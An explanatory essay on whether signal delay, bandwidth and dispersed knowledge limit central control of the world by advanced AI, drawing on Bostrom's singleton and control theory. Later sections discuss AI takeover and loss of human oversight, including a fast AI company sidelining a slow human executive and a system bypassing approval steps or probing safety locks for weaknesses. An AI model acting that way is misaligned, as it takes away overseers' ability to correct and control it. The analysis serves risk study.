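# Whether communication and latency limits constrain central control by advanced AI

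## What central control means and why delay might limit it

Central control by advanced AI means that one capable AI system, or a few people in command of one, could direct the whole world's affairs from a single centre. Many accounts of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humanity, assume such control, and so do some hopeful accounts of the future. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people, though he admits deep uncertainty. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) connects his suggestion with the image of a benevolent AI dictator.

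Anyone who governs from a centre has to receive news and send orders, and both take time. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* describes how authority travelled no faster than a person on foot before there were mounted couriers. Ancient Israelite communities, for example, relied on runners and messengers for law, warnings, political instructions and the dates of the ritual calendar. A signal in an optical fibre now covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away, and a reply takes just as long. Indirect cable routes and equipment delays make the actual times somewhat longer. Signals take minutes to reach Mars and years to reach the nearest stars.

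A more intelligent AI system can spend less time deciding, but its signals take just as long to cross an ocean. Some writers conclude that no system, however capable, could run a world from one place. Others think that AI removes most of the obstacles that defeated human planners and emperors. Much of the disagreement arises because "control" covers arrangements with very different needs.

### Bostrom's singleton

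A world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level is usually called a singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples of major features are taxation and the allocation of territory, which governments usually settle over months or years.

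The definition covers more than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes cases with no central governing body. If every advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, those cultures together would count as the "agency". A moral code that rewarded its followers could spread until everyone obeyed it, and could produce the same result if it was prescriptive enough to coordinate all of society. The EA Forum's entry on the term states the requirement more loosely: humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

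Bostrom also writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many different independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine in charge might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanaging. *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, likewise describes a singleton that allows diverse forms of organisation within strict limits.

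Bostrom says that some technologies would help a singleton to form, including surveillance, reliable lie detection, better communications and AI. As more of life and the economy moves online, however, wider use of encryption could hinder the kinds of singleton that rely on strong centralised control, presumably because a centre cannot act on messages it cannot read. Bostrom does not list communication delay as an obstacle, but distance does enter his definition of a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and several singletons could exist at once only if they were too far apart to affect one another.

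### Delay, bandwidth and feedback

Electricity supply is a good example of what delay does, because it includes both very fast and very slow processes. Suppose a single grid joined every continent, which no grid does today, and a central AI system controlled it. The wires store almost no energy, so generators have to match demand from moment to moment.

Latency is the time between an event and the arrival of news or an order about it. For a controller, the round trip usually matters most, because the controller has to hear of a fault and then get an instruction back to where it happened. Computing time adds to this delay. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry per second. A channel can have both high bandwidth and high latency, as a lorry full of hard disks does. Buying more cable gives the grid's control centre more readings per second, but each reading arrives no sooner.

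Control of most things that fluctuate works through a feedback loop, a cycle of measuring a process, deciding what to do, acting and measuring again. In a power station, a device called a governor measures the turbine's speed, opens a valve to admit more steam or water when the speed drops, and measures again to see whether the correction was enough. The entire loop fits inside one building. An AI system on another continent could in principle do the governor's job, but in every cycle the measurement would have to travel across the world and the command would have to travel back.

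How much a delay matters depends on the time constant of the process being controlled, which is roughly how long the process takes to change significantly if left alone. For the simplest processes, engineers define it as the time taken to complete about 63 per cent of the move to a new resting level. After a short circuit on a high-voltage line, engineers want the line disconnected within about a tenth of a second. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current begins to fall at once and can reach dangerous levels within seconds. The water behind a hydroelectric dam rises and falls over weeks or months, and the stock of power stations takes decades to replace. A round-trip delay of a fifth of a second is too long for disconnecting the short-circuited line, awkward for correcting the falling frequency, and irrelevant to managing the dam.

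### Four kinds of central control

Under real-time command, the centre chooses every action using current reports. Every generator, line and substation would send readings to the AI system, which would set every valve and switch in the world. If a falling tree short-circuited a line in Chile, the circuit breaker there would stay closed until the centre ordered it to open. This arrangement depends on communication more than any other. The round trip has to be shorter than the time constant of the fastest process under control, the channels have to carry all the readings, and a severed cable leaves a region without control.

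Central planning is slower. The centre sets targets and allocations at intervals, and others carry them out. The AI system might send each power station a schedule every evening of its hourly output for the next day, and decide once a year which stations to build and which to close. Governors and local engineers would deal with everything in between. A delay of a fifth of a second does not matter for a schedule sent once a day. But the centre needs to know a great deal, and some of it is dispersed knowledge, meaning facts about particular times and places that are held by many people and often never written down. An engineer may have noticed that one turbine sounds wrong in cold weather. A factory manager may know that the night shift could stop for an hour with little loss, and may have no reason to tell anyone.

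A centre can also govern by central enforcement, in which it sets limits, watches for breaches and stops them, and leaves everything else free. Under this arrangement, companies would own the power stations, trade electricity and set their own prices. The AI system might forbid only a few things, such as an unlicensed data centre large enough to run a rival AI system. It would look for large unexplained loads on the grid and cut them off, but would not need to know what households use electricity for. This is close to Bostrom's subtle enforcer, and it serves the first of the two powers in the definition, the prevention of threats. How quickly the AI system must act depends on the breach it is trying to stop. It has ample time to notice a data centre that takes months or years to build, but almost no time to stop a saboteur who can black out a continent in seconds.

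Delegation to copies means letting local copies of one AI system make decisions on the spot, guided by the same goals. Every substation would have its own copy, and the one in Chile would open the breaker there without asking anyone. Ordinary automatic equipment already acts locally, but it follows a fixed rule, while a copy of a capable AI system could also handle situations that no designer had foreseen. Whether this counts as central control is debatable, because no order from a centre causes the action in Chile, yet the same goals guide the decisions in both Chile and Norway.

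The main risk here is that the copies will disagree. Even with the same goals, two copies may make incompatible choices if they have seen different reports. This risk grows during a partition, a break in communication that splits a network into parts that cannot reach each other. Over longer periods, the copies in Chile and Norway could also come to pursue different goals through value drift, a gradual change in what an agent or institution aims at.

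One AI system could use all four methods at once. It could run copies of itself in the substations, set a daily schedule, prohibit a short list of actions, and send direct orders in the few cases where they would arrive in time. A physical limit may therefore rule out one kind of control over one process without affecting the others.

### The argument from limits

The case against central control by AI draws on several literatures, and its parts seldom appear together. Set out as premises, it runs as follows:

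1. An AI takeover, or a singleton, needs central control.
2. Central control needs reports to reach the centre, and orders to return, before the situation changes.
3. At the scale of the world, delay, bandwidth and dispersed knowledge prevent this.
4. Delegation cannot restore unity: local decision-makers who act for themselves will not go on acting as one.

Therefore central control of the world by an AI system is impossible, or would be unstable if it ever came about.

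The argument works only if "central control" means the same thing in the first two premises, which is harder to ensure than it looks. If it means real-time command, it requires a timely exchange of reports and orders almost by definition, but the first premise becomes doubtful because a singleton of Bostrom's kind might leave nearly everything to others. If it means central enforcement, the first premise is much more plausible, because an agency that could not stop threats to itself would not be a singleton. But reports and orders then have to travel only fast enough to stop a breach before it succeeds, and the third premise holds only if the centre would fail to do even that.

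The three limits in the third premise also differ in kind. The speed of light sets a minimum delay that no technology will reduce. Bandwidth has grown enormously and can grow further, at a cost. Dispersed knowledge may not be a transmission problem, since even the fastest channel cannot carry a fact that nobody has recorded. An advance in AI could therefore weaken one part of the premise without affecting another.

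The strong form of the conclusion is that central control is impossible, and the weak form is that it is unstable. If control is impossible, there is no reason to fear it or hope for it. If it is only unstable, an AI system might still seize power and hold it briefly, which could be long enough to do permanent damage.

The limit on knowledge has the longest history. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no single mind could ever possess the facts needed to direct an economy, and his followers hold that greater intelligence does not solve the problem. The AI company Thinking Machines makes the same case in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, arguing that productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held, so a centralised intelligence would face the difficulty that defeated central planners. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are sceptical for broader reasons. In the Knight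 First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they list "omniscient bureaucracies" among the stories about AI that do not impress them, and expect a messier collision between imperfect machines and imperfect institutions.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that no governing authority could respond to a conflict many light-years away soon enough to make a difference. *Federated Minds*, an essay on the physical limits of computing, applies similar reasoning within a single AI system. It argues that a superintelligence that kept growing would have to divide into separate agents, because the speed of light and the size of atoms limit how fast any one line of computation can run, and the links between closely cooperating lines multiply faster than the lines themselves. These agents might begin with identical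 knowledge and intentions, but the essay predicts that the division would still have consequences.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig challenge the premise about knowledge in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI turns much local know-how into data that can be sent to a centre, and lets the centre process far more of it, which makes central direction more feasible and efficient. They accept that finite signal speed would keep some decisions local even in an economy run entirely by AI.

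Some writers dispute the premise about delegation. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which copies of one AI system replace every manager, making the firm much more like the product of a single mind than any company can be today. He gave this picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. Lukas Finnveden and co-authors go further, arguing that advanced AI could hold an institution to the same goals for a very long time.

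## How delay limits a feedback loop

Physics sets a minimum for the time that reports and orders take to travel between a centre and the things it controls.

| One-way distance | Light in a vacuum | Light in optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Across a large chip (3 cm) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.15 nanoseconds |
| Across a data centre (300 m) | 1 microsecond | 1.5 microseconds |
| Across a continent (4,000 km) | 13 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
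| To the far side of the Earth (20,000 km) | 67 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |

Radio and laser signals travel through air or space at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, so an AI governing the world could cut the delay by about a third by using them instead of fibre. A signal sent straight through the centre of the Earth at that speed would reach the other side in only 42 milliseconds, but nobody knows how to send useful amounts of data through rock that fast.

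The next table compares a round trip of a fifth of a second with the time constants of several processes. The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Process | Time it takes to change significantly | A 0.2-second round trip, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prices on an electronic exchange | 10 microseconds to 1 millisecond | 200 to 20,000 times as long |
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | 0.1 seconds | Twice as long |
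| Car in traffic | 1 second | A fifth |
| Grid frequency after a large power station fails | 5 seconds | A twenty-fifth |
| Temperature of an industrial furnace | 1 hour | 1 part in 18,000 |
| Epidemic that doubles every three days | 3 days | About 1 part in a million |

A controller on the other side of the world is too slow for the first two processes but can easily handle the last two. For the car and the grid frequency, the outcome depends on how good the controller is. These are the interesting cases for AI, because a more intelligent controller might make up for some of the delay. A simple model gives the exact amount of delay it can make up for.

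### Correcting a quantity that drifts

Suppose a drone has to hover over a mark while random gusts push it back and forth along a line, and a distant controller steers it. Call the drone's distance from the mark *x* and the total round-trip delay *T*. The simplest rule is proportional control: the controller orders the drone back towards the mark at a speed proportional to the last distance reported. In symbols,

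dx/dt = −k · x(t − T) + gusts

The gain, *k*, sets how strongly the controller reacts. With a gain of 0.5 per second, a controller that receives a report that the drone is 2 metres off orders it to return at 1 metre per second. Each gust is independent of the ones before it. If nobody corrects the drone, the gusts add one square metre every second to its variance, which here means the average squared distance from the mark.

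With no delay, the variance would settle at 1/(2k). A larger gain would always reduce it, and a large enough gain would keep the drone as close to the mark as desired.

Delay limits how high the gain can be. If the drone is swinging steadily from side to side and the delay equals a quarter of a full back-and-forth swing, the order based on its farthest point arrives just as it passes over the mark. The drone then gets its hardest push when it needs none, and overshoots. Substituting a steady swing x = cos(ωt) into the equation shows that the push exactly sustains the motion when ωT = π/2 and k = ω, so kT = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die away if kT is below this value and grow without limit if it is above, even if the gusts stop. The gain therefore has to stay below 7.9 per second at a delay of 0.2 seconds, and below 0.79 at 2 seconds.

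A stable controller may still be a bad one. Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato (2021), in *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?*, give the variance at which the error settles:

variance = (1 + sin kT) / (2k cos kT)

A controller that corrects weakly, with kT = 0.1, lets the drone wander, and the variance is 5.5T. One that corrects too strongly, with kT = 1.5, is so close to instability that the variance reaches 9.4T. The variance is smallest, at about 1.53T, when kT equals its own cosine, which happens at 0.739. With a 0.2-second delay, this minimum is 0.31 square metres, or a typical error of 55 centimetres.

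### What a cleverer controller can gain

A proportional controller ignores its own recent orders, so during the delay it keeps reacting to old reports as if those orders had done nothing. A better controller uses the orders to estimate the drone's current position and bases its corrections on that estimate instead of the reported position. Engineers have built predictors on this principle since the 1950s. In this model, prediction reduces the variance to *T* + 1/(2*k*) and the gain no longer has an upper limit, so a strong enough drone can bring the variance arbitrarily close to *T*.

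No controller can keep the variance of the drone's position below *T*. The position at any moment is the sum of two parts. The first is everything the controller could have known about and corrected, which is zero at best. The second is the effect of the gusts that have struck since the last report the controller could act on in time. Those gusts are independent of everything the controller knew, so its orders could not have been chosen to cancel them, and over a time *T* they add a variance of *T*.

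With a delay of *T*, replacing a proportional controller with a perfect one therefore reduces the variance from 1.53*T* to *T*, or by about a third. A proportional controller placed closer to what it controls can do better than that perfect controller if its delay is less than 65 per cent of *T*. For example, a local proportional controller with a delay of 10 milliseconds has about a thirteenth of the variance of an ideal central AI system with a delay of 200 milliseconds. Computation time also adds to the delay, so a predictor that made the whole loop more than 53 per cent slower would do worse than the proportional controller it replaced.

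This floor assumes that nobody can foresee the gusts. Real disturbances are often partly predictable, and greater intelligence can help far more with those. Suppose that each gust fades over about two seconds instead of striking at random from moment to moment, and that the controller receives wind readings as well as positions. If the gusts cause the same long-run drift, the floor at a delay of 0.2 seconds falls from 0.2 square metres to about 0.0006, because the wind hardly changes while the message is in transit. An AI system that found similar patterns in electricity demand or road traffic could manage either well from far away, but it still could not prevent the errors caused by disturbances that came without warning.

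### Processes that grow

A drone that nobody corrects merely drifts. Fires, epidemics and bank runs feed on themselves, and a small error becomes a large one if nobody acts. The simplest model adds a term that makes the error grow at a rate *a*:

dx/dt = a·x + correction + gusts

A gust that struck *s* seconds ago has by now grown by a factor of exp(as). Adding up the squared effects of all the gusts that arrived during the delay gives the new floor for any controller:

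variance ≥ (exp(2aT) − 1) / (2a)

When *aT* is small, this is almost the same as *T*. When *aT* exceeds one, it grows very rapidly. The table assumes a growth rate of 1 per second, at which an error doubles in about 0.7 seconds.

| Delay (seconds) | Floor if the error only drifts | Floor if the error grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 11,000 |

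Simple controllers fail well before the bottom of the table. The physics paper *Heat production in a stochastic system with nonlinear time-delayed feedback* (2024) restates the condition under which proportional control stabilises such a process. In the notation used here, the gain *k* must exceed the growth rate *a*, and the delay must be shorter than arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²). As the gain falls towards the growth rate, the longest tolerable delay rises towards 1/a but never reaches it. If *a* is 1 per second, any gain between 1 and about 15 works with a delay of 0.1 seconds. With a delay of half a second, the gain must be between 1 and 2.5, and with a delay of one second or more, no gain works.

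In theory, a predicting controller has no such cut-off, but the theory assumes no limit on the strength of its corrections. A real fire brigade, for example, has a fixed number of engines. If the strongest possible correction is *U*, an error larger than U/a grows faster than any correction can reduce it. The larger the errors that build up during the delay, the sooner one of them passes that point.

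In the spring of 2020, the engineer Francesco Casella applied this kind of analysis to COVID-19. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) fitted a simplified model to the outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom. The delay in the model came from testing and reporting, not from communication lines. Most people took a test only after serious symptoms appeared, several days after they had become infectious, and the results could take a week or more to reach the authorities. Infections that double every three days increase about tenfold in ten days.

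Casella compared two policies. Under suppression, the government imposes drastic restrictions once active cases reach a threshold. This can work if the measures are strong and early, but reported cases keep rising for the whole length of the delay, even though new infections begin to fall at once. Active cases peaked at eight times their number on the day of the decisive measures in Italy, and at ten times in France, so a government that waits until its hospitals are half full acts far too late. Under mitigation, which was the British government's policy until 16 March 2020, the government lets the virus spread and keeps adjusting restrictions so that hospitals never overflow. Casella found this infeasible when each case infects far more than one other person, because the delay, the growth and the uncertain effect of each measure together prevent the feedback loop from working.

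Other engineers were more hopeful. *Covid-19 and Flattening the Curve* (2020) found that simple feedback made a planned epidemic policy more robust and effective, even with imperfect measurements, though it described the work as preliminary and the question as open. Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022), in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, examined which data a government should use to adjust its interventions. Counts of new infections are available earlier but are noisy and hard to obtain. Hospital and intensive-care counts are reliable but lag behind infections, and the extra delay can make the feedback loop unstable.

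These delays do not favour local control over central control. A mayor waits as long for test results as a world government does, and the 0.2 seconds that the speed of light adds for the world government is negligible by comparison. An AI system would improve its control of an epidemic more by buying faster tests than by moving its computers closer.

### Chaos

Prediction can compensate for delay only as far ahead as the process can be predicted. In a chaotic process, such as the weather, two nearly identical starting states grow apart exponentially until one no longer helps predict the other. If errors double every two days, halving the error in today's measurements extends a forecast by two days, and making the measurements a thousand times better extends it by only about twenty days. Better measurements help even less in the atmosphere, because errors in the smallest eddies double within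 minutes and then spread to larger scales. Meteorologists generally put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks, and expect better computers and instruments to extend it only slightly.

A feedback loop needs a forecast only for the length of its own delay, so chaos limits it less than it might seem. Weather can be forecast up to about two weeks ahead, which is about six million times longer than a signal's trip around the world and back. Chaos is a more serious obstacle to central planning, in which the centre commits itself in advance. A schedule for wind farms issued on Monday has to suit Thursday's wind, and a plan for next year's harvest cannot rely on a forecast of next year's storms. A planner can respond by revising the schedule more often, holding reserves, or leaving late adjustments to people on the spot.

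### When more communication makes control worse

Designers of networks of many units have usually assumed that performance is best when every unit receives information from every other, and that only cost prevents this. Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato tested this assumption for networks in which communication takes longer as the number of links rises.

Ballotta and colleagues model a ring of units, such as drones trying to fly at the same height. Each unit receives reports from its *n* nearest neighbours on either side and uses them to correct its difference from the group. Every report arrives with the same delay, which increases with *n*. They show that the total variance is the sum of a network term and a latency term. As links are added, the network term falls because disagreements between opposite sides of the ring no longer have to be resolved through a long chain of neighbours, while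 the latency term rises because every correction is slower.

In a ring of fifty units, where each unit received reports from *n* neighbours on each side and the delay grew in proportion to *n*, the best design had *n* = 2, or four neighbours in total. All-to-all communication needed a delay twelve times as long and performed worse. For units with momentum, which take time to change speed, using reports from only the nearest neighbour on each side worked best in one version of the model. On a random network, the best design used reports from up to two steps away. When the delay grew only with the square root of *n*, the best number of links was higher.

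This result depends heavily on the assumption that links slow one another down, so it does not prove that decentralised systems beat centralised ones in general. Links do slow one another down when many devices share a wireless channel, or when messages hop through a chain of weak transmitters. They need not do so on fibre with spare capacity, where the delay comes mostly from distance. If the delay did not depend on the number of links, adding links would change only the network term, and all-to-all communication would perform best. An AI system with the resources of the whole world could often escape this trade-off by buying more bandwidth.

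The controllers are also very simple. They react in proportion to delayed reports and make no predictions. In the basic version, even a unit's report about itself arrives late, and adding a distant link delays reports from neighboring units. A better design would act immediately on local readings and use distant reports as they arrive, which is roughly how power grids divide the work. An extra report cannot make an ideal controller perform worse, provided that it does not delay the others, because the controller can ignore it. Ballotta and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of local controller face the same trade-off.

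The paper also uses "centralised" in an unusual sense, to describe a network in which every unit hears from every other and decides for itself. It does not model a single hub that collects all the reports and issues all the orders, which would need far fewer links. Its result is good evidence that connecting every unit to every other can reduce performance in a crowded network, but weak evidence about a world government with its own cables.

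### Does a faster mind suffer more from delay?

Another argument is based on the speed of thought. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while the circuits on a chip switch billions of times, so an AI system might one day think a million times faster than a person. A delay of 0.1 seconds would then feel like 28 hours. Light would travel only 300 metres in what felt like a second, so the system could converse at a natural pace only with minds in the same building. To a mind a billion times faster than a person, a message to the far side of the Earth would seem to take more than three years to arrive. Some people conclude that very fast minds would drift apart into separate cultures, as human groups did when news travelled on foot, and that a singleton would be unlikely.

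For a mind sped up by a factor of a million, a message would seem to take 28 hours, roughly as long as next-day post. This is less alarming when compared with history. Letters across the Roman Empire took weeks, and the empire held together for centuries. A factor of a billion would be much more troublesome, but a mind that fast would have to fit its working parts into a very small space, since light moves only 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second.

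More importantly, thinking faster does not speed up the outside world. A furnace that takes an hour to cool still takes an hour, however long that feels to its controller. The drone's variance depends on the delay and the gusts, both measured in ordinary seconds, and the speed of thought affects it only by changing how long the controller takes to decide. A faster mind therefore has a shorter total delay and controls the drone at least as well as a slower one. If waiting for a report is tedious, it can do other work or suspend itself until the report arrives.

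*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes the same argument about scientific progress. A superintelligent system would begin with the knowledge of its time and could add to it only as fast as physical experiments allowed. Since important breakthroughs take months to years, the paper predicts "an explosion in slow motion". The general rule is Amdahl's law, from computing, which states that the parts of a job that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole job can be. If thinking takes 90 per cent of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 10 per cent, infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster.

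Speed is still valuable. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a room in which people can spend far more time than passes outside. It finds surprisingly few uses for such a room, partly because of Amdahl's law and partly because of the heavy burden on the people inside. Most of that burden would not apply to an emulated human brain, so the essay argues that an emulation would benefit from the extra time. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company with the usual total computing power but only a fifth of the usual staff, who work fifty times slower and whose best members are less able. Anyone who expects that company to fall far behind should also expect much faster automated researchers to pull far ahead of today's researchers.

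Subjective delay therefore matters mainly when the thing to be controlled thinks as fast as the controller. If a rival AI system is also a million times faster than a person, it has the equivalent of more than two days to think during every round trip of a signal from a centre on the other side of the world. In the growth model, such a rival raises *a*. Electronic trading firms already rent space for their computers inside the exchange's building, because a competitor a few kilometres nearer would get its orders in first. Delay could matter in the same way in a contest fought in software, such as breaking into a network and defending it. If the rival needed to build a factory or move an army, that work would still take an ordinary length of time.

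### The slow chief executive

The gap in speed applies much more immediately to people who try to direct AI systems. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. In Clark's retelling (*Import AI 435*, 2025), several working weeks pass at the company every time the executive goes to bed. At that rate, eight hours of sleep would last almost seventeen days at the company. The staff mean well, but they cannot stop work for that long, so they devise procedures that need the executive less and less, until the company runs without the executive.

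Even a perfect connection to the office would not help the executive, because all the delay lies in the time a person takes to read, think and answer. It also doesn't help that the outside world runs at its ordinary speed, because the executive is trying to control the company, which has sped up. Aguirre adds two further difficulties. An executive can absorb only a small part of what the company knows, and the company's goals may come to differ from the executive's. Aguirre concludes from these difficulties that meaningful human control of superintelligence is essentially unattainable on the present course of development.

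AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the danger to a car's stopping distance. Even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before the brakes begin to work.

The analogy's reach depends on the kind of control the executive wants. Approving every decision in real time fails quickly at a ratio of fifty to one. An executive who used something more like central enforcement could instead list a few actions in advance that the company may not take without a signature. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* argues that such compulsory waits constrain the most capable systems most, because a slow system can fill the wait with searching it would have had to do anyway, while a very efficient one has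 little such work left. But the paper concedes that the method fails against a system that bypasses the approval process and acts before anyone can respond. Locks that work without human involvement might hold such a system back if it could not break them, but the company in Aguirre's story has fifty days to look for a weakness for every day the executive has.

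## How much information a controller must receive

Even with no delay, Aguirre's chief executive would struggle, because one person can take in only a small part of the information in a large company. A world government would face the same problem on a larger scale. The bandwidth it needs varies enormously depending on what it is trying to do.

### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described regulation as a game. One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row of a table. The other, R (for regulator), sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and R tries to make it *a* every time.

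| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, R can still get *a* against the first two disturbances, but the third produces *b* or *c*. With only one response, R has no influence and all three outcomes occur. This is because no letter appears twice in a column, so each response produces *a* against only one disturbance. In any such table with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the number of different outcomes is at least *r*/*c*.

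Ashby used the word "variety" for the number of distinct possibilities, and named the result the law of requisite variety: "only variety can destroy variety". With variety measured in bits (the logarithm of the number to base 2), the law becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

A regulator can match its response to a disturbance only after receiving information about which disturbance occurred. Ashby therefore concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

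A controller needs enough capacity to send orders as well as to receive reports. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general has ten signallers who each send him 60 letters a minute, at 2 bits a letter, for eight hours a day, which gives him 576,000 bits of reports daily. He can dictate 500 bits of orders a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. If the enemy's movements varied by more than his orders could, better reports would not help.

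Ashby also applied the law to dictators. By his reckoning, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", although people commonly said his control was total. Ashby left this claim to be tested in the future. The figure covers only what one man could personally decide, and a dictator's officials supply variety of their own. An AI system with a billion copies would have far more than one man-power, but its copies would still need information about the disturbances they were meant to correct.

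The law is also less strict when one response suits many disturbances. Ashby showed that if each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log *k*. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online explanation, attributes a similar reduction to buffering, which absorbs disturbances without anyone responding to them. A tortoise's shell absorbs bites and blows, and a battery absorbs small swings in electricity demand.

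The amount of information a controller needs therefore depends heavily on how many outcomes are acceptable. Under central enforcement, almost any outcome is acceptable, so the controller can respond to nearly everything by doing nothing. Under real-time command, every valve and switch must produce a particular outcome, so the controller needs a separate response for each combination of disturbances that requires one.

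### The data-rate theorem

Ashby's game has no clock. For errors that grow over time, control theorists have worked out how many bits the controller needs at each step. They usually begin with a linear system, in which doubling every error and correction doubles all their effects. The error in such a system is a mixture of patterns called modes, and each mode, if left alone, multiplies by a fixed factor λ at every step. A mode is unstable if the size of its factor is greater than one. By the data-rate theorem, a controller can stabilise the system only if its channel carries more than

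R = sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable modes

bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the general proofs for systems without noise, and Nair and Evans with a version for noisy ones. If a system has three modes with factors of 4, 2 and 0.5, the first needs 2 bits and the second needs 1. The third dies away unaided and needs none, so the channel must carry more than 3 bits per step.

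A single error that doubles at every step shows where the number comes from. Suppose the centre knows that a drone is somewhere within a stretch 1 metre wide. One step later, the stretch is 2 metres wide. A one-bit report can tell the centre which half the drone is in, which brings the stretch back to 1 metre but no narrower. If gusts add a further width *d* during each step, one bit per step is not quite enough, because the uncertainty grows by *d*/2 every time.

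With *M* possible messages instead of two, the centre can divide the stretch into *M* parts, and the uncertainty after each report settles at

width = d / (M − 2)

Three possible messages, or about 1.6 bits, hold the uncertainty at *d*. Five bits reduce it to a thirtieth of *d*, and ten bits to about a thousandth. Each extra bit roughly halves the uncertainty, but the next gust still adds its full width before the centre receives a report of it. After the first few bits, sending reports more often reduces the controller's error more than adding detail to them, though it also uses bandwidth.

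A controller needs little information to keep an unstable process stable. Stabilizing a process that grows at a rate of 1 per second, like the one in the earlier table of delays, takes at least about 1.44 bits per second. A constant delay makes the errors larger but does not change this minimum. For an epidemic that doubles every three days and spreads evenly through a country, the controller needs little more than one bit every three days. Good management takes far more information. A government that wanted to know each day which of 32 levels the infection had reached in each of a million neighbourhoods would need 5 million bits a day, about 15 million times the minimum for stability. Some processes are stable without any reports. An unheated house settles at the outdoor temperature, and a controller needs temperature readings only to keep it warmer than that.

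The theorem assumes that the controller knows the growth factors and can make corrections of any strength. Stabilisation can still be possible when the growth factors are unknown. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that uses a limited number of bits to stabilise a system growing by an unpredictable factor.

Control is harder over unreliable channels. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, showed that the average rate of a noisy channel is not enough to determine whether it can support control, because an error from misreading an old report keeps growing until the controller corrects it. On many such channels, very large errors remain more common than engineers would like. For example, if a channel loses one message in ten at random, the probability of ten losses in a row is one in ten billion. But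 an error that doubles with each lost message becomes about a thousand times larger during that gap, and a more intelligent central controller still cannot recover the lost messages.

### Does the centre need a model of the world?

Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that a controller needs a model of whatever it controls, in addition to reports about it. If so, an AI system that governed the world would have to contain some sort of copy of the world, which sounds like a severe requirement.

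Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. They defined an optimal regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, measured by lowest entropy. If a regulator's actions in the same state of the system sometimes led to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could make outcomes more predictable by favouring whichever was already more common overall. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each state, and the simplest one can do this by always taking the same action in a given state. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model. They concede that other optimal regulators need not be models, but say that those are unnecessarily complex.

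A list of instructions such as "if the river is high, open the gate" would meet this definition, although it doesn't describe rivers. A reader of *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes the AI researcher John Wentworth as calling the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading in mathematics. The same discussion mentions a thermostat that heats a room to 350°F, the temperature of an oven, and counts as a good regulator because the result is so predictable.

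Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, using a different idea of a model. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as it receives information. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent. This explains how many simple artificial creatures can perform their tasks without an apparent model.

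Neither theorem shows that a central AI system would need a detailed simulation of the world. A good model of the world would still be very useful, mainly because a controller that can predict most of a report does not need to receive all of it.

### Cables, data and readers

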